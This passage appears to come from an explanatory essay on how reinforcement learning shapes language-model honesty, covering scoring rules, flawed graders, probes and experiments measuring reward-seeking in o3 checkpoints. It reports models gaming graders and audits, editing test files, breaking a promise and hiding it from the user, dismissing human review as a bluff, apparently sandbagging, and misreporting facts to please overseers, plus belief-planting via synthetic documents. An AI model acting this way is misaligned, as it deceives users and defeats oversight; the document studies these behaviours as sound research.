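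The same incentive exists when training compares several answers to one question. Suppose a model guesses four times and says "I don't know" four times, and one guess is right. The correct guess gets an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven answers get −0.125 each, so the advantages sum to +0.5 for the guesses and −0.5 for the "I don't know" answers. If every guess is wrong, the model learns nothing. "I don't know" therefore never gains from an update, however rarely the guesses are right.

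The model can learn to guess this way without representing a grader or wanting its approval. As in Turner's account, the update strengthens whatever produced the rewarded answer, which here was a tendency to name a date. The guess may even be honest under Friedl and colleagues' definition, which only requires the model to give the value it considers most probable. The guess misleads people because it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right but looks the same as an answer the model is sure of.

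The proof shows the direction of the incentive but not how much of the problem the incentive explains. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for much of the problem, because developers optimise their models to score well on them. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare models developed under different scoring rules. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search fails.

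### Charging for errors

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error, with "I don't know" still worth 0. Answering then pays if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, but that corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) A model that gives its best answer a 30% chance expects

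$$0.3 - 0.7\times 3 = -1.8$$

from answering, so it should admit ignorance. At 80% it expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and should answer.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that benchmarks state in their instructions how confident a model must be before it answers, as some human exams state their penalty for wrong answers. One model could then do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence exceeds that threshold. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model would do best on some benchmarks and a bold one on others.

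Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used a similar rule as a training reward. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" an amount $r$ that they varied between runs. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, giving it has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" when $2p-1>r$, or $p>(1+r)/2$. They trained two small models, Qwen-3-4B and the 2-billion-parameter Granite-3.3, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The table shows the percentages of correct, wrong and "I don't know" answers after training.

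| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Qwen: correct / wrong / don't know | Granite: correct / wrong / don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

At the highest setting, Qwen was right on 82% of the questions it attempted, compared with 67.5% before training, when it had to answer every question. Granite stopped answering, which probably lost it some reward, because at the setting below it was right on 71% of its few attempts, above the 65% needed. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the pattern across settings is clear.

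On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so the reward had almost no such answers to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained the model to imitate a dataset in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model declined 39% of the problems but got only 57% of the rest right, while a model that had skipped the imitation stage answered everything and got 66% right. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different rewards. Still, the "I don't know" examples were unrelated to what the model knew, and it seems to have learned to say the phrase without learning as well when to use it.

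Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, had more success with a reward that looks too generous. A judge compared each answer with documents retrieved from the web and gave 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it scored the same as a correct answer, and a model could have received the full reward by never answering.

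The penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented this because, as in the derivation from Li and colleagues' work, it preserves the starting proportions among answers with equal rewards. If the starting model's answers to a question are 60% correct, 30% wrong and 10% "I don't know", removing the wrong ones leaves six correct answers for every "I don't know". If they are 5% correct and 10% "I don't know", the same training leaves two "I don't know" answers for every correct one. The trained model therefore answers "I don't know" more often on questions where the starting model was weak, even though nobody measured its confidence.

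Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in this way and tested it on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. It declined 55.2% of them, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, though it still got most of those wrong. Declining at random would have left accuracy at 22.3%, so the model was fairly good at picking out the questions it would get wrong. Correct answers fell only from about 20% of all questions to 18%. When the experimenters made the model guess, it did as well as before, so training had not reduced its knowledge.

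With a weak drift penalty, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers that left the judge little to contradict. The model also did worse under some other rewards. When a judge scored the general quality of its answers, the share of false claims in its longer texts rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

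### Scoring a stated confidence

Instead of making a model choose between answering and declining, developers can ask it for a probability. They then need a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to someone who reports their real probability. A standard one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported confidence $q$ and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the real probability is $p$, the expected penalty is

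$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when $q=p$. With a belief of 0.3, reporting 0.3 gives an average penalty of 0.21, and reporting 0.9 gives an average penalty of 0.57.

The Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting a confidence of zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtract the Brier penalty from the usual point for a correct answer. With an accurate report, the expected reward is

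$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which rises with $p$. The model does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting its real confidence in it. For the earlier example with candidates at 40%, 35% and 25%, the expected rewards are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.06. Not every proper scoring rule works here. The logarithmic score has no limit on how bad a penalty can get, and with it a 30% answer has an expected reward of about −0.31, so a model would do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

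A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. One or both of these paragraphs were removed from two thirds of the examples to create real uncertainty. The table compares the resulting model with one given ordinary training on correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right at that confidence.

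| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model in the middle row had a calibration error of 0.37 and a Brier score of 0.37, exactly what a model would get if it were right 63% of the time and always said it was certain. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. This isn't surprising, because no reward had depended on its stated confidence, but it means that anyone who asked the model how sure it was would have learned nothing about whether its answer was correct.

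The reward improved calibration much more than instructions did. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained for calibration had an error of 0.09 even when Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis. The trained model was less well calibrated on other datasets, where it sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

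### The probability of being accepted

A scoring rule rewards accurate predictions of the outcome that enters the score. During training, that outcome is the grader's verdict. If a checker accepts every correct answer and a fraction $f$ of wrong ones, the probability that it accepts an answer is

$$a = p + (1-p)f.$$

If a model gives its answer a 30% chance of being true and the checker passes every correct answer and half of all wrong ones, the probability of acceptance is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Under Damani and colleagues' combined reward, the model does best by reporting a confidence of 0.65, which gets an average reward of 0.42, while honestly reporting 0.3 gets 0.30.

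The model's answer can change too, because the reward now favours whichever answer the checker is most likely to accept. Suppose another answer has only a 20% chance of being true, but the checker would always accept it if it were true and would accept it 70% of the time if it were false. The checker then has a 76% chance of accepting it, so the model should give that answer instead and report 76% confidence in it.

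Developers who measured calibration with the same checker would not detect the overconfidence. Among answers reported with 65% confidence, the checker would accept 65%, even if only 30% were true. If the developers knew that the checker passed exactly half of all wrong answers, they could calculate the 30% from the 65%. But that rate probably varies from question to question, and estimating it requires a better checker.

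Penalties for errors have the same weakness. With a threshold of 0.75 and a checker that passes half of all wrong answers, answering increases the model's expected reward whenever $p + (1-p)/2 > 0.75$, or when the model is more than 50% sure. With a threshold of 0.5, it does so at any confidence above zero. Chen and colleagues' judge has a similar gap. It checks only for contradictions, so a false claim about something the retrieved documents don't mention gets the full reward.

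*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper from a team led by Pin-Yu Chen at IBM, tested an extreme case. In one of its four "vulnerability games", models answered questions and also reported whether their answers were correct, and the experimenters audited these reports. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models that faced infrequent audits learned to claim they were correct whether or not they were. They found this strategy by chance, and training amplified it.

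An audit that rarely happens is equivalent to a checker that passes most false claims. As an illustration, let a claim of correctness earn 1 point unless an audit exposes it as false, in which case it costs 3 points, and let an admission of error earn 0. With a belief of 0.3 and audits of one claim in ten, claiming to be correct earns

$$1 - 0.1\times 0.7\times 4 = 0.72$$

on average. Audits would have to cover more than 36% of claims before admitting a probable error paid better. A model doesn't have to know about the audits to learn this, because always claiming success is an easy habit to reinforce. The experiment therefore shows that the reports stopped carrying information, which is bad enough for an oracle, but it doesn't show that the models knew which of their claims were false.

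How far such habits spread is less clear. IBM's article describes the exploits as general skills, but the paper's abstract says only that they transfer in "structured but limited ways".

### Correct answers that the reasoning doesn't support

A model can also be right without giving any good grounds for its answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained on the correctness of its final answers. One problem asked for every pair of functions that satisfies a given equation. The model tried two simple pairs that failed, then produced the correct pair without deriving it. It checked this pair only for $n=1$ and presented it as the only solution.

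Mang and colleagues call such a jump a *miracle step*. Four annotators classified 131 flaws in the model's solutions that reached the right answer, and 21 were miracle steps. The others included generalising from a few cases, assuming without proof that a triangle was equilateral, and numerical coincidences, as when crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4.

To find out where the miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. In one of the competitions, answers range from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one only about 6% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the model had seen some of these problems in pretraining and remembered the answers.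 Mang and colleagues accept that this evidence is only correlational.

If that explanation is right, the model did have grounds for its answer, but they weren't the ones it gave. The final answer might well be honest even though the derivation is fabricated. This is a bigger problem for an oracle than for a maths contest, because people who can't check an answer directly have to judge it by the reasons it comes with.

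Larger models reached correct answers through flawed reasoning less often. On 32 problems that the small model had only ever solved by flawed reasoning, GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with flawed reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with flawed reasoning. These rates aren't typical, because the problems were chosen to invite such flaws.

Mang and colleagues then replaced the checker with a reward model that scored each whole solution against a list of requirements for that problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Irrelevant mistakes in otherwise sound solutions rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the model now wrote out more steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the requirements and judged the results, which could have favoured the new method, but human annotators largely agreed with its verdicts and found no sign of such a bias.

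Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training on final answers to questions about images. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but almost all of the gain came from answers that the model's reasoning didn't support. The share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their reasoning rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. In one example, the reasoning concludes that $X=-11$ but the final answer is 10, which matches the answer key.

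Having a judge rank the accepted answers to each question by the quality of their reasoning worked better. Accuracy rose to 55.9%, and 54.7% of answers were both correct and consistent. However, a judge also measured consistency, and basing the reward on a judge's opinion of the reasoning again gives the model an incentive to be persuasive.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the reasoning they write in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning off at each point, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability it gave the final answer with the probability it gave after the full reasoning. If the difference is close to zero throughout, the model had settled on its answer before it started reasoning. They also tested whether a second model gave the same answer when it saw only the reasoning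 as when it saw the question too.

Across 40 tasks, training a 3-billion-parameter model on correctness reduced the reasoning's influence on the answer in 19 and made the reasoning less sufficient for the second model in 17. Only tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points reliably improved on both measures. On tasks where both scores ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so the written reasoning contributed very little. Yu and colleagues fixed this without losing accuracy by adding both measures to the reward.

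### Whether models register their own errors

A model might state all its answers with equal confidence and still distinguish internally between those it knows and those it has made up. The probabilities it assigns to the words of its answers may reflect this distinction. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but matched it much less well afterwards.

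Probabilities that are too high overall can still be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for random scores. The Qwen model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.50 for the confidence it stated and 0.72 for the probability of its answer's words. The word probabilities therefore gave some indication of its errors that its stated confidence did not. On mathematics, the AUROC for word probabilities was only 0.52, possibly because the model had already settled on an answer while reasoning and then gave that answer a high probability whether or not it was correct.

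Another approach is to train a probe on the model's internal activations to recognise its correct answers. Damani and colleagues tried this and got an AUROC of just 0.55. A full language model trained to judge the same answers from their text reached 0.66, so the errors were detectable, but the probe could barely detect them. They probed only the final layer and only after reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this result whether training removed a signal that was there before.

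Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a stronger signal. They gave ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters both answerable and unanswerable questions, the latter including questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Before each model wrote anything, they measured how much more it favoured the most likely first word of an answer than the most likely first word of an admission of ignorance. This difference separated the two kinds of question with an average AUROC of 0.811. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

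Nguyen and colleagues traced the preference to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the model. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and those in later layers pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly. The researchers conclude that the models have the information needed to recognise unanswerable questions but fail to act on it. The average doesn't settle this, because a model could recognise most unanswerable questions and completely miss the 27% it tries to answer. A small classifier trained on the same components provides better evidence. It improved decisions about whether to answer by 12.2 percentage points, so some of the information was evidently there and unused. But amplifying the components that favour abstention by as much as a thousandfold hardly reduced the wrong decisions to answer, so the problem can't simply be that their signal is too weak.

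In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) compared 13 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to see what changed during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. At each checkpoint, they planted errors in the model's solutions to school arithmetic problems, such as adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to detect them. The probes' AUROC for the added-3 error stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, with no trend. A different probe could easily tell early checkpoints from late ones by the activations at the final answer (0.93), but not by those at the reasoning steps.

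Training this model on correctness did not strengthen or weaken its internal signal of an error. The training was mild, raising first-try accuracy only from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the answer key was right, so the training gave the model no incentive to lose track of errors. The probes also detected mistakes that someone else had inserted, and the model's internal state on those mistakes may differ from its state when it makes up a date.

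### Why a probe's reading may not be a belief

The best evidence that probes can recover knowledge that doesn't appear in a model's answers comes from models deliberately trained to be wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model with Bob in the prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

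The probes were trained only on prompts with Alice and then applied to prompts with Bob. With Alice, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could have learned to track either one. The same ambiguity exists between the translator and the simulator in the SmartVault. In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the probe was trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. In later layers, the results were less predictable.

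The set-up favoured the probes because each model had to retain the right answers to keep answering correctly for Alice. A model that learns from a flawed grader has no equivalent of Alice for whom it must answer correctly. If the grader always accepts the almanac's date for a bridge, the model may come to represent that date as the answer. This could partly explain why Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on a model trained against ordinary rewards, although probes can also fail for more mundane reasons.

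Even a successful probe may be responding to surface features of the text that happen to accompany true statements. Bangera and Gupta checked for one such shortcut, the overall size of the activations, and found that it couldn't detect their planted errors. Mallen and colleagues found that even probes with random weights sometimes separated true statements from false ones fairly well, once labelled examples were used to set which end of the scale meant "true".

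A model's activations can also contain information that does not affect its behaviour, and most accounts of belief require a belief to guide behaviour. Bangera and Gupta respond to this objection that their method did detect a change at the final answer. That shows the method is sensitive, but not that the model uses the error signal.

Labels are the hardest problem for an oracle. People can label examples for a probe only where they know the answer, so a probe that classifies all those examples correctly may be detecting the truth, the model's belief, or the answer a careful grader would accept.

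## Experiments that change what a model believes its grader rewards

Like a probe's labelled examples, a model's correct answers fit more than one explanation. The same problem arose when researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and its scores looked perfect until someone moved the coin.

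Changing a model's beliefs about its grader can test whether it is serving that grader, much as moving the coin tests what a game-playing agent pursues. A reward-seeker should change its behavior in response, while a model with only useful habits, the kind Turner describes in *Reward is not the optimization target*, should carry on as before.

### Why the prompt is a poor place for the new belief

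The easiest way to change what a model believes its grader rewards is to tell it in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried this on two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, one from early and one from late in a run of reinforcement learning. The prompt said that the grader preferred one coding style and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. Both checkpoints tended to follow the grader's preference, but how strongly they did so depended on which part of the prompt held the statement, and neither checkpoint consistently favoured the grader more than the other did. GPT-5.5, a later model, favoured the grader's preference by 19 and 40 percentage points, but adding a one-line label to the user's message turned these leads into deficits of 9 and 5.

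This is probably because a model can detect when someone has planted a conflict between its grader and its developer. In one case, GPT-5.5 wrote, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI". A model that identifies a possible trap may side with OpenAI because it predicts that the real grader will reward that, and its answer then looks the same as one given out of loyalty.

### Two copies trained on opposite documents

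Højmark and colleagues settled on *synthetic document finetuning*, which puts the belief into the model through further training. The model learns to predict the text of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that all treat a claim as true. Afterwards it tends to behave as if the claim were true, without anything in the prompt that might arouse suspicion.

The experimenters' main example is a matter of taste in the programming language Python. To pick out the names that begin with A, a programmer can write a one-line list comprehension, or a for-loop that goes through the names and adds the matching ones to a list. Both give the same result. The experimenters first describe an imaginary world in which OpenAI's automatic graders reward comprehensions, and another in which users prefer for-loops. A language model breaks each description into separate facts and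 expands them into about 4,600 documents, roughly 10 million tokens. In one document, solutions with comprehensions pass 96% of the graders' quality checks. The experimenters train one copy of the model on both sets of documents, train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped, and give both copies the same programming tasks.

The documents describe what graders and users prefer but never show an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model might imitate that AI. An earlier experiment at Anthropic also used two opposing sets of documents, but one set described Claude as driven to maximise reward. If a model cheats after reading that set, it may only be imitating the character described.

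Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, define the *grader gap* as

$$\text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Here $f$ is a feature such as using comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is its opposite. $G_f$ means the model has learned that the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means it has learned that the opposing party prefers $\neg f$. The table applies this to three imaginary models.

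| What the model serves | Comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops | Comprehensions when the grader wants loops and users want them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its grader | 90% | 30% | +60 points |
| Its users | 30% | 90% | −60 points |
| Neither | 70% | 70% | 0 |

A model's own tendency to write comprehensions raises both rates, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Rates close to 0% or 100% have little room to move, so for averages across tasks the experimenters convert each rate $R$ to its log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting.

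### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused part of o3's training that included no safety training, so the results don't describe the publicly released o3. They tested three aspects of coding style with three parties (the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership) and, as a control, an invented European law. This took 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint.

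Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's lead over each of the three other parties grew between the early and late checkpoints, with an estimated probability of nearly 1 for each. Preferences among the other parties changed much less, although users probably gained a little on the European law (a probability of 0.98). The grader's lead clearly grew on short programming exercises, but on coding tasks that came with an ethical dilemma, the probability that its lead over users grew was only 0.17.

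Using a for-loop harms nobody, so the experimenters also tested whether the model would break a promise. In one test, the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a programming task, but the supervisor grants the necessary rights only if the model promises never to use that tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set said that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership demanded finishing tasks at all costs. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

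| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap in log-odds is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The gap is also small early and large late in a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report.

In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken promise as a failure, and worked out that the unit tests would fail if it kept the promise. It then made the promise, broke it and didn't tell the user. The experimenters chose this transcript for its clarity, so it isn't evidence of how the model usually reasons.

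Both sets of documents pushed the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its rate before the finetuning, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. This can't explain the gap, since both sets discuss honesty, but it does affect how to interpret the 87%. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about that often before the finetuning, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished changed very little. The large change came from learning that the grader wanted honesty. A natural explanation is that the model already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, which was probably true of most of its training. It could keep a promise, and usually did once it believed that the grader would reward it for doing so.

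### Models whose loyalties are known

Nobody knows in advance whom o3 tries to please, so its results can't show whether the method works. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they prompted the model to act for the chosen party, kept the transcripts where it did, rewrote its reasoning so that the preference appeared to be its own, and trained it on the edited transcripts.

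On short programming exercises, the method identified the right party every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points against users. On the other three sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The experimenters attribute this to the version rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the extra training had to overcome this. The gap did move towards users on all four sets of tasks. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that the sign of a single gap is less reliable than a change in the gap between two versions of one model. The main finding about o3 is a change of this kind.

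They also tested models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, on programming tasks until they learned to pass by changing the test files. This is reward hacking, but a model can do it without being a reward-seeker. For example, it could mark every difficult test as "skip" without having any concept of a grader. A reward-seeker may also do flawless work if its grader is sound. Still, a model that finds varied and elaborate exploits is more likely to be thinking about what the grader rewards, so the method should show a larger gap for it.

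On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. This fits Redwood's independent impression that gpt-oss-120b had adopted reward hacking more strongly than Kimi. The documents may also have worked less well on Kimi because they were all about OpenAI, which isn't its developer.

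The gpt-oss-120b result is hard to explain as a narrow habit, because the documents never mention changing test files, and changing test files has nothing to do with list comprehensions. The Countdown experiments couldn't rule out a loose habit of taking shortcuts, but for this model a general goal of doing whatever passes seems more likely.

### Other ways to get the same gap

The first version of the method, which had no opposing party, failed. When the experimenters trained the leadership-pleasing model on documents about a European regulation that favoured comprehensions, it began to write them, reasoning that OpenAI's leadership would want to comply with European law. The experimenters call this *belief transfer*. An honest assistant could similarly reason that graders probably reward comprehensions because users like them. Teaching the model that users want the opposite is supposed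 to block this inference.

The block works only if the model has both preferences in mind when it acts. The o3 checkpoints could usually say what each party preferred when asked directly, but their reasoning during the programming tasks included the grader's preference far more often than the others, which hardly appeared. A model that remembers only that graders reward comprehensions might still be guessing what users would like.

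Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model best recalls the preferences of the party it aims to please, and one of their checks supports this. After training on documents about both parties, the leadership-pleasing model correctly recalled the leadership's preference almost every time, but the European law's only 27% of the time. After training on only the documents about the law, it recalled the law's preference every time. If a model recalls its grader's preferences most readily because it aims above all to please its grader, then uneven recall is part of what the method is meant to measure.

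o3 also got better at recalling preferences during training, which could have widened the gap even if its tendency to favor the grader's preferences had not changed. The experimenters repeated the analysis using only attempts in which the model's reasoning recalled at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly. The grader's lead over each opponent still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each case. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts on any of the ten alignment-themed tasks, so the estimate comes from a small and unusual sample.

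Another possibility is that the late checkpoint believed the documents more firmly. The control pairs, such as users against European law, are a weak safeguard against this. Firmer beliefs would magnify whatever preference the model had, but its preferences among those parties were close to zero, so there was little to magnify. A constant lean towards the grader could therefore seem to grow only because the beliefs became firmer. The checkpoints did equally well on direct questions about the grader's preferences, which counts against this explanation, but such questions may be a poor test of how firmly a model believes something.

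In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) give a good reason to doubt these experiments. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged in a debate. Next they trained it on programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Models that learn to cheat this way often start to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by blackmailing someone in a simulated office. Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable largely prevents this, so sincerely believing that it is acceptable should have prevented it too. Instead, models with the implanted belief scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without it.

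In the same study, documents linking reward hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning did have the intended effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They tested one model and measured what it learned from later training, whereas the grader experiments measure behaviour straight away. Their finding still bears on the promise-breaking test. "Graders like comprehensions" is unlikely to contradict anything a model believes, but "graders prefer honesty to finished tasks" probably contradicts what o3 had learned. If the documents had failed to override that, the late checkpoint would have kept breaking its promise in both conditions, and the gap would have been small. Shallow beliefs are therefore a less convincing explanation of a 78-point gap, but they could easily hide reward-seeking, so a small gap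 in a future model wouldn't be very reassuring.

Readers of the study have also objected that the model may find the documents about graders more believable, because a grader with a strict policy on quotation marks is easy to imagine, while a company's leadership with such a policy is faintly absurd. The experimenters had two o3 checkpoints rate the documents for realism on a 20-point scale. The late checkpoint's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, and the drop was similar for all four parties. This is weak evidence, because the model was reading the documents in a prompt instead of learning from them. Another objection is that the study examines only the model's behaviour, not its internal representation of the grader.

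Graders are also more closely associated with programming than company leaders are, so a model that reasons more about code might reason more about graders. The experimenters propose a test in which the grader conflicts with Python's official style guide, but they haven't run it. The honesty results are weak evidence against this explanation, since keeping a promise isn't a matter of coding style.

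Random variation between runs is a smaller concern. Most figures come from a single finetuned copy, but when the experimenters repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates were within 4 points of each other. The real variation is probably somewhat larger, because the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%.

It is harder to dismiss the concern that the experimenters' choices influenced the results. They revised the documents and the training recipe many times before the results became reliable. They also rejected the version with the preferences in the prompt, partly because it didn't show the increase in reward-seeking they expected during training. Choosing a method this way risks favoring the one that confirms the experimenters' expectations. The Redwood models help address this concern because the experimenters applied the same recipe to them without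 retuning it and got the results they had predicted.

### A number that scores

Researchers studying the same o3 run built a simpler test. The prompt asks for a number, and a stray field hints, contrary to the instruction, that an odd number will score well. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3, which had gone through safety training. It did so under various wordings of the instruction and names for the reward field. When the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, the late checkpoint deciphered and followed it.

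Warnings reduced this behaviour but did not end it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would read its reasoning whenever it did. In some of these cases it reasoned that the warning was a bluff, because the dataset was too large for anyone to check, and that "there is no actual human review".

The hint is in the prompt, so this test has the weakness described earlier. The model may take the hint to be the real request, and its reasoning goes through so many possibilities, so repeatedly, that a reader can find support for almost any interpretation. A confused model can therefore appear to be acting strategically. In a separate test, o3 appeared to underperform deliberately so that OpenAI would deploy it, and critics eliminated the behaviour with two different prompt changes that clarified what the user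 wanted. The explicit warnings make simple confusion less likely in the number test. But the increase during training may not be typical of such tests. Højmark and colleagues ran five others that didn't involve invented documents, including one with odd and even numbers. The early checkpoint favoured the grader more in two of them, the late checkpoint did in two, and they tied in the fifth.

Researchers also disagree about why a model would pursue the score so openly. Some argue that it must pursue the score for its own sake, because a model with a long-term plan would avoid revealing itself over something so trivial. Others reply that this checkpoint had never been trained to look well behaved, so it had no reason to expect that openness would harm it. Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of model as reward-seeking. The distinction matters little to someone relying on an oracle's answers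 today, but a model with a long-term plan might stop satisfying its graders once they could no longer affect that plan.

### Setting the grader against the truth

In all these experiments, the grader's preferences conflict with the wishes of a person or organisation, or with an instruction, rather than with the truth. Whether to use a list comprehension has no true answer, and breaking a promise is an action, even if it involves deceit. For an oracle, the important question is whether it would give an answer it believes to be false because it expects the grader to accept it.

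The closest result comes from the check on the leadership-pleasing model's memory. The experimenters had taught this model that European law prefers comprehensions and that OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops. They asked it what the law preferred, which has a correct answer within the world of the documents. In a closer analysis of 312 replies, 31% were correct and 33% swapped the two preferences. In another 18%, the model recalled both preferences correctly, considered what the leadership would like to hear, and gave the leadership's preference as the law's. These answers are dishonest under Friedl and colleagues' definition. But the experimenters had trained this model to please the leadership, so the result shows that a model can misreport a fact to please someone. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning produces models that do this.

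A direct test would need only a small change to the method, with the truth taking the developer's place. For the Orsby bridge, one copy of a model would learn from documents that the bridge opened in 1874 and that the graders' answer key says 1871. The other copy would learn the reverse. If $T$ stands for the truth, the gap is

$$\text{rate}_{1871}(G_{1871}, T_{1874}) - \text{rate}_{1871}(G_{1874}, T_{1871}).$$

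A model that always states its belief would answer 1874 in the first case and 1871 in the second, for a gap of −100 points. An evaluation simulator's gap would be +100 points.

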